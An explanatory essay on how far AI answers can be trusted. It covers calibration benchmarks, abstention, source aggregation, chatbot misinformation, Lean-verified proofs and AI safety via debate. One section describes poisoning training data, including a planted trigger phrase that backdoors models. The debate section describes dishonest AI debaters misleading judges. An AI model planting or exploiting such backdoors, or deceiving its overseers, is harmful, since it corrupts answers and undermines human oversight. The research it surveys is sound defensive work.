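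Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which range from advanced mathematics to the anatomy of hummingbirds. The *Nature* paper describing the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports results for models that had to give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The calibration error here uses the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. The bottom three rows come from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, last updated in or after September 2026. The last column gives the approximate calibration error of a system with the same accuracy that always claimed to be 100% sure.

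| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| First on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Third | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

Calibration errors have fallen since GPT-4o, but part of the drop is automatic, because the error of a system that is always certain falls as it gets more questions right. The top model's error of 39 is only slightly lower than it would be if the model were always certain. The second and third models are almost equally accurate, yet one has an error of 20 and the other 51. Better calibration is therefore possible at the same level of ability, even on questions this hard.

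The exam probably exaggerates overconfidence, because its organisers kept only questions that several leading models had failed on. A model that is right on 60% of the answers it gives 60% confidence will still look very overconfident if it is judged only on its mistakes. Models released later were not used in the selection, but the same questions may mislead them too. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked as overconfident. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

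### Does calibration improve with capability?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they had kept private. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation and the exact words of well-known books, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each question had four options, so a system that guessed at random and said 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103. Five of the models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

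In each family, larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same generation. Some extra reasoning seemed to help GPT-5, whose score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort but was slightly worse, at 0.121, at high effort. Newer models weren't always better, since some older models scored better than Flash-Lite, one of the most recent.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a low Brier score as good calibration, but accuracy lowers the score too. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.143 just by saying 82.7% every time. Its confidence levels improved on that by 0.04. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with only 70.5% of the answers right. Saying 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence levels were worth about 0.10. The volunteer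 knew less than the best models and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One person is a very small sample, though.

Other studies also find that more capable models tend to be better calibrated, but not automatically. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) examined training models on feedback from a better-informed teacher. Under the standard method, models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters gave an average confidence close to 100%. Under a version designed to correct this, confidence followed accuracy, and a model with 8 billion parameters became about as well calibrated as the leading models.

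### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Calibration depends at least as much on the kind of question as on the model. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve models to give a confidence level with each answer. On multiple-choice medical exam questions, the large models had expected calibration errors close to zero. On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, all twelve models had errors between 49 and 84 percentage points. A model that seems trustworthy on an exam may therefore give misleading percentages when someone asks about a minor historical figure.

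Models are also overconfident on questions about less familiar cultures. In *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions written in many languages, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they gave their confidence as above 90%. GPT-5.2 at high effort had the lowest reported calibration error, 34 points, and Qwen3-Next had an error of 68. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but had an error of 39.

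In tests from autumn 2026, Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had newer models read values from pictures of charts and answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% on both tasks. It was right 97% of the time on the charts, so it looked almost perfectly calibrated there, but only about 82% of the time on the documents. Claude Fable 5 was closer to calibrated on the documents but underconfident on the charts, where it stated 89% confidence and was right 97% of the time. The study is small, and Sánchez warns that some of its conclusions depend on how an automatic grader marked the answers.

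*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested how well six leading models could judge a writer's age. For five of them, confidence was either uninformative or misleading about whether an answer was right. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure mostly showed which model had answered.

Each of these studies shows one or more models giving much the same confident figures where they no longer apply, though none shows that a model must be overconfident when given something new. This is a problem for users, who often can't tell which of their questions are unusual. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that people may trust an exact percentage too much even if it is accurate on average.

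### Can confidence decide when to abstain?

A badly calibrated system can still abstain well if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, if answers it rates at 99% are right 80% of the time and answers it rates at 95% are right 40% of the time, abstaining below a cut-off between the two removes the less reliable answers. Given enough similar questions with known answers, someone can also convert each stated confidence into the success rate that usually goes with it. Wu and colleagues found that this conversion made the models' confidence more reliable. Asking a model for several candidate answers, each with a probability, also helped.

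They also propose a score for systems that may abstain, which averages over all the penalties a user might have in mind. A right answer given with confidence s earns s points, and a wrong one earns

s + ln(1 − s).

A wrong answer given at 90% confidence loses about 1.4 points, and one given at 99% loses about 3.6. This scoring rule is proper, like the Brier score, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o averaged −5.06, far below the zero it would have scored by abstaining every time.

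In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to use instructions alone to change when models abstain. They asked the model to state its confidence, urged it to be truthful and humble, and told it that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. They tested this on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known people and things.

| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
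|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 97% | 53% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% |
| I-CALM instructions | 56% | 36% |
| The most confident 56% of answers | 56% | 32% |

The I-CALM instructions cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from about 52 to 20 per 100 questions, and its right answers from about 45 to 36. With those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence, so a model that accurately estimated its chance of being right would have been right on more than 70% of the questions it answered. GPT-5 mini was right on about 64%. Keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better for this model, but the instructions worked better for the other two models in the comparison.

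Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to judge answers from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. They trained it on 8,000 answers to quiz questions from the TriviaQA collection and used 500 more questions to adjust its confidence. They tested thresholds of 65% and 85%, and the system gave an answer only when the component's confidence was above the threshold. Averaged over both thresholds, the system answered 31% of new TriviaQA questions, with an error rate of 14.5% on those it answered. When the researchers instead used Qwen3-14B's own judgment of its answers, adjusted in the same way, the system answered 20% of the questions, with an error rate of 23%.

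They then used the same component, without readjusting it, on NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. The component still did better than the model's own judgment, but it let through so many wrong answers that abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

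## Can answers be more reliable than their sources?

For most questions about the world, a system's evidence is what people have written, some of which is wrong. Source reliability is the probability that a source's claim on a given kind of matter is true. A system can be more reliable than its sources if it combines several of them, but not if it only repeats one.

### When a majority beats its members

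The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved this in 1785. Suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and a mistake by one doesn't make the others any more likely to be wrong. The majority is right when at least three of the five are right, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

(There are ten ways to choose which three sources are right and five ways to choose which four.) With 101 such sources, the majority would be wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 questions. The table shows how changing the conditions affects the result for five sources.

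| Five sources | Each is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 83.7% |
| All copying one source | 70% | 70% |
| Independent but poor | 40% | 31.7% |
| Sometimes misled by the same evidence | 70% | 78.0% |

The last row is the most realistic. Sources that never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, training or assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. In this example, the evidence is misleading on one question in five. Each source is right 85% of the time on the other questions and 10% of the time on the misleading ones, which averages 70%. Adding more sources helps a little, but even a million together would be right on only 80% of the questions.

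Someone who knows how reliable each source is can do better than count votes. If the sources are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives a source with reliability r a weight of

ln(r / (1 − r)).

A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% source outweighs two 70% sources but not three. A source that is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, because its "yes" is evidence for "no".

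### Grading sources without an answer key

Usually nobody knows these reliabilities in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the sources' answers alone. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, apply the same approach to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists separately looked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs, and nobody knew which men really had it. The calculation has four steps:

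1. Take the majority opinion as a first guess about each man.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each radiologist misses thickening, and how often each reports it when it isn't there.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each man has it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method needs at least three radiologists. With two, there are five unknowns (two error rates for each radiologist, and the share of men with thickening) but only three independent numbers in the data. With three, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

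Walter and Irwig estimate that 5.4% of the men had thickening. The second radiologist seemed to miss 36% of cases, and the other two about 24% and 25%, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. But the method assumes that the radiologists make mistakes independently, both among men with thickening and among men without it. Walter and Irwig warn that doctors with similar training often misjudge the same patients. When that happens, the method overestimates their accuracy and underestimates that of a colleague who doesn't share their mistakes. The second radiologist may have been the least accurate, or the other two may have been making the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from only three radiologists.

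### Why agreement isn't enough

A second explanation fits the X-ray results exactly as well as the first. It swaps the men with thickening and the men without it, and changes the error rates to match.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 5.4% have thickening: cases missed | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| If 5.4% have thickening: false alarms | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
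| If 94.6% have thickening: cases missed | 98.9% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| If 94.6% have thickening: false alarms | 76.5% | 64.4% | 74.9% |

The second explanation is absurd, but nothing in the radiologists' answers rules it out. The calculation arrives at the first one because it starts from the majority opinion. Sources that are mostly right can produce exactly the same pattern of agreement as sources that are mostly wrong in the same way, which is called the identification problem. Choosing between the two explanations takes independent knowledge, such as an autopsy or a reason to think radiologists are competent.

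Truth-discovery algorithms apply the same idea to websites and databases. They give more weight to sources that agree with the accepted answers, use the new weights to revise those answers, and repeat the process. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the birthplaces of six politicians.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
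| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right every time, though the majority says Obama was born in Kenya. Li and colleagues use the table to show how an algorithm can choose a correct minority answer, but the agreement in the table can't justify choosing source 2's answer here. Sources 2 and 3 each agree with the majority on four politicians and disagree on one, so swapping the two sources, and swapping Washington with Obama, would leave the pattern unchanged. An algorithm that used only agreement could identify source 1 as the weakest, but it would need other evidence, such as Obama's birth certificate, to rank source 2 above source 3.

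Li and colleagues report that even a few known answers can improve these algorithms. Without any, the algorithms usually start by giving all sources equal weight, which works badly when most sources are unreliable. In one task, 62% of the true answers came from only one or two of the 18 sources. Some algorithms also check for copying. Two websites that both give Lincoln's correct birthplace may have found it separately, but if they share several unusual mistakes, one probably copied the other. Copying from a good source doesn't leave this clue.

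Logic can provide a partial check. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked pairs of language models to judge claims and their opposites, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake, even if nobody has checked which claim is false. But if both accept only the false claim, the check can't distinguish this from both being right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that without known answers, the rate at which both models accept both claims is the highest minimum anyone can guarantee for how often they accept the same false claim. For some pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, while contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were.

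Asking people to predict how others will vote can also help. Most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proves that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always correct such errors, by constructing two cases with identical votes and confidence but different right answers. The paper's solution is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outvoted, so "no" gets more votes than predicted. Over 490 questions, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It still depends on some people having the right evidence.

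### Must trust rest on a record?

Two witnesses with no known record can sometimes vouch for each other. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model a witness who is reliable with probability ρ and otherwise answers as if at random. If a claim has probability h beforehand, and an unreliable witness would make it with probability a, then after n independent witnesses make the claim its probability is

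hxⁿ / (hxⁿ + (1 − h)yⁿ), where x = ρ + a(1 − ρ) and y = a(1 − ρ).

Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, and unreliable witnesses pick a suspect at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he did it rises from 1% to about 50%. If a second witness also names him, it rises to 99%, because two people guessing at random would hardly ever pick the same suspect. The probability that each witness is reliable also rises, to 98%.

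But suppose Smith's photograph was in the newspaper, and every unreliable witness names him. Two witnesses who name Smith then raise the probability of his guilt from 1% to only about 4%. How strongly their agreement supports his guilt therefore depends on what unreliable witnesses would have said, which we can't learn from the agreement alone.

David Hume argued in 1748 that we should trust testimony only because experience has shown that people's reports usually match the facts. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, and that a child who demanded evidence first would never learn anything. C. A. J. Coady added in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has done the checking Hume's view requires. Most of the facts people check testimony against also come from testimony.

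Coady also argued that no community's reports could be mostly false, because nobody could then work out what its words meant. This argument works well against the absurd explanation of the X-rays. If radiologists wrote "thickening" mostly when there was none, we would conclude that they used the word to mean its opposite. The argument is weaker when a community shares a mistake about one subject. For decades, doctors agreed that stress and excess acid caused most stomach ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was usually responsible. Reid may well be right that trust is a reasonable starting point, but estimating how reliable a source is on a particular subject takes some evidence from outside that source.

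### How language models handle common errors and conflicting pages

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested the effect with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were usually less truthful than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the popular falsehoods better. These results are now out of date, because developers have trained later models to reject such falsehoods and the questions have spread across the web.

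A model that looks things up has to choose between pages that disagree. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models real web pages that argued for opposite answers to controversial questions. The models mostly favoured the page more relevant to the question's wording. Signs of quality that matter to people, such as scientific references, had little effect. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that judged claims from built-in knowledge alone scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1, and step-by-step reasoning added only about 0.06. Evidence that people had selected for quality helped much more.

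Asking several AI systems the same question is less useful than it seems, because they often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model got the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

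Part of the reason may be that the systems draw on the same sources. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that, in a test of six chatbots on regional news, English Wikipedia was the most cited source overall and among the top three in every region, though only one of the six regional news services publishes in English. Choosing models from different developers gives limited protection against shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues classified claims using the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method this share rose slightly.

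### Text planted for machines to read

Someone who wants a model to give false answers can plant text in its training data. Daniel Alber and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* that replacing just 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful medical statements. Standard medical tests didn't reveal the damage. The same year, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters needed about the same number, although the larger had trained on over 20 times as much text. The test planted a hidden behaviour, not a false belief, so it doesn't show that 250 documents could change what a model says about a well-documented event.

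It is easier to publish false pages and wait for chatbots to find them. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The Decoder reported that in one NewsGuard test, six of ten chatbots repeated a story from the network about the speaker of Moldova's parliament. Blocking the websites may not be enough, because Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting them in March 2025 but then cited the network's social media posts.

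In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to the chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining the ability to search the web over that year. The rate of false claims rose as the chatbots answered more questions. In January 2026, the rate was just over 28% for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

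Researchers dispute how much the network matters. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* (2025), found that only 5% of the chatbot responses they collected repeated the disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda websites. These references appeared mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered, so the researchers blamed gaps in coverage more than manipulation. The studies also used different questions. NewsGuard deliberately includes prompts that assume the false claim is true or ask for help spreading it, so its rates are a poor estimate for ordinary use.

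A later experiment is more encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, all six rejected the premise, as Russia had shelled it. Compared with the first page of ordinary search results, the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context.

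NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. This fits a finding by Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

### News answers and corrections

Good sources don't guarantee good answers. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 45% includes true answers with missing or misleading sources, so it is not the share of answers that were false.

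Some of the errors came from old information. After Leo XIV became pope, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini still named Francis as pope, though Copilot also gave the correct date of his death, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*. The chatbots introduced other errors themselves. In the BBC's first study, from February 2025, they had altered or invented 13% of the quotes they attributed to BBC articles, DW reported. In these cases the answers were less reliable than their sources. A model can also invent facts even when its training text contains no errors. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that first study to 37% in the BBC's part of the second, so the systems were improving.

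Publishing a correction doesn't ensure that a chatbot will use it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake images circulating online, before and after it published its fact checks. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Before publication, Grok identified an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real, and two Gemini models did the same with a fake image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission. All three were still making these mistakes after Full Fact published its corrections. Another model repeatedly labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

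A list of errors doesn't show how often chatbots make them, and judging a picture is harder than finding an article about it. Full Fact got better results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which put 22 questions about public life to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation around the more sensitive civic questions. The chatbots repeatedly gave outdated figures and presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Both errors can come from a source that was right about a different time or place.

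### When AI writes the sources

The Pravda network uses AI to write many of its articles, and AI-written text now makes up a substantial part of the web. Training on this text can damage models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each new model trains on the output of the one before, rare content disappears first, and later models eventually produce nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original human text alongside the new text largely prevents this. Real developers are closer to the second case, since they can keep their old data.

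The loss of independence may be harder to fix. AI can rewrite one article in a hundred different ways, so the articles no longer share the wording that would reveal them as copies. A system that counts them as a hundred sources will be far too confident. If a chatbot's mistake gets into an encyclopedia, and other chatbots then cite the encyclopedia, the mistake can seem to have independent support even though all of it comes from one bad answer.

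### Measuring instead of asking

Sometimes a system doesn't have to rely on what its sources say. Li and colleagues describe a search for the height of Mount Everest that returned 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The first figure was the most common, but they treat the third, from Wikipedia, as the truth. In 2020, China and Nepal announced a new measurement of 8,848.86 metres, or about 29,032 feet. None of the three figures exactly matches that measurement, so choosing the best source would still have given a slightly wrong answer.

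An AI system can convert metres to feet by running a calculation, and it can read a thermometer or ask a laboratory to test a sample. In mathematics, a formal proof can remove the need to trust whoever found it. But instruments can be faulty, and they can't measure an event that left no trace. Someone also has to report what they show, so most people still rely on testimony for the new height of Everest.

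Measurement can make testimony more reliable without replacing it. Suppose someone picks 20 of a source's claims at random, checks them directly and finds that 15 are right. A source that was right only half the time would get at least 15 right about 2% of the time, so this one is probably right more than half the time on claims of the same kind. The result is much weaker evidence about claims that nobody can check, because a propagandist who expects to be checked can take care to get the checkable ones right.

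## How could anyone check an answer nobody already knows?

If one person says that Goldbach's conjecture is true and another says it is false, one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A machine could likewise give thousands of answers that nobody knows to be right or wrong. Even if they were all correct, its users would have no good reason to rely on it unless they could tell it apart from a machine that was often wrong. Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it, but it can also be harder. In the consistent reasoning paradox, for example, even having a correct solution may not be enough to detect a machine's mistake.

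### Answers that come with a proof

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying two numbers:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

Cole said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone can check the multiplication in a few minutes, without trusting Cole or knowing how he found them. Computer scientists call the factors a certificate, meaning extra information that makes an answer easy to check.

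A theorem's certificate is its proof, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. It rejects the proof if even one step in a million lines is invalid. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 show how useful this is. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Anthropic's formal proof at 73,000 lines and OpenAI's at 440,000. Few people will read proofs that long, and they don't have to. Aaronson writes that the Lean versions certify the proofs to a higher standard than journals normally demand.

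Someone has to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean can't check whether it matches what people meant. For example, the claim that the permanent is much harder to compute than the determinant is false in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same in those systems, so the permanent equals the determinant. A formal statement of the claim therefore has to exclude them.

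Lean would catch that omission, because a false statement has no valid proof. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a similar example, in which Fermat's Last Theorem is written as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the claim as a meaningful statement but would reject every proof of it.

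Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no such n would exist, so the theorem would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a one-line proof. A formal theorem can also be sensible but weaker than the theorem in the paper it accompanies. According to the Xena Project, of 290 OpenAI papers released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. The website Artificial Wasteland examined 26 of its own Lean files and described the results in *The Footprint Moved*. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

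Reading a statement can take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project suggests that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it is supposed to check. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper also proves that no program can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, even with a device that solves the halting problem. These problems matter to someone checking whether the written argument is sound, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as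 long as the formal statement is right.

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of a separate checker called nanoda. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that separate checkers are worth much, because he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura thinks they still help, because the disproof needed a different bug to get past each program, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs.

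Lean now also comes with con-leche, a kernel with a proof that it is consistent. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the official kernel checked that proof, and that the proof assumes a form of set theory is consistent. This still requires some trust, but very little compared with trusting the author of a long proof. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

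A formal proof shows only what follows from its assumptions. It could establish that a dose is safe if a certain model of the kidneys is accurate, but checking whether the model fits a particular patient requires laboratory tests.

### How much a perfect record proves

When an answer has no certificate, people can look at how often the system has been right before. If its error rate is r, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is

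(1 − r)ⁿ.

A system with an error rate of 0.1% would get 3,000 answers right in a row only about 5% of the time. So if checkers find no errors in 3,000 answers, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. In general, if they find no errors in n answers, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 5% when n is large.

Confirming a very low error rate therefore takes an enormous amount of checking. To support a rate of one in a million, checkers would have to find no mistakes in three million answers. At one minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A single error among 3,000 answers raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Developers also replace their models every few months, and strictly speaking the count starts again each time.

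The rule assumes that the checked answers are a random sample of the answers people will rely on. Nobody can draw such a sample if some of those answers can't be checked. Suppose a hospital compares an AI's readings of scans with biopsy results. Doctors mostly order biopsies when a scan looks suspicious, so a perfect record on 3,000 biopsies is almost no evidence about tumours the AI missed in patients who never had a biopsy.

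Questions with known answers are also unusual because people have generally written more about them, so a model is more likely to have learned the answers in training. One remedy is to record the model's answers to questions nobody can settle yet and check them later. This works for forecasts and for guesses about conjectures that someone later proves. A good record on such questions shows that the model isn't just repeating known answers. But the record takes time to build, and it leaves out questions that never get settled.

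### Letting two systems argue

A person who can't find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when someone points it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems to point out the flaws in each other's answers. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

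"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument, made up of the replies each side thought were its best, rather than a full list of arguments about Alaska and Bali.

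The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge makes her split the total, and she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob knows there are only 10 in the upper half, so he challenges that figure, and Alice has to split it again. Within seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, such as 81, which Alice has to call prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and that 81 is 9 × 9. For the primes up to a trillion, 40 rounds would be enough.

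Irving and colleagues use this idea to show how far a limited judge could get in theory. For example, in the subset sum problem, a judge working alone can quickly confirm a "yes" but not a "no". In a debate, Bob can say that no group of numbers adds up to the target, and Alice can win by producing one. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

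Real debaters don't play perfectly, and the original scheme could require the honest side to do an impossible amount of work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed versions in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that can take exponentially more. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another difficulty, which came up in trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make a long argument in which every step looks plausible and neither side can find the wrong one. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to say why. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a version in which one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that the honest debater can win without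 finding the exact flaw, but only if the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

Experiments have had mixed results. Irving and colleagues had a small image classifier judge handwritten digits from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without a debate, and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. Those agents could reveal only real pixels, whereas people and language models can make false claims. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for the right and wrong answers to hard reading questions, and the arguments didn't make people more accurate.

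Later studies had better results when the judges couldn't read the text at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters had read a story and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% when they heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges got 88% of questions right, compared with 60% without seeing any arguments.

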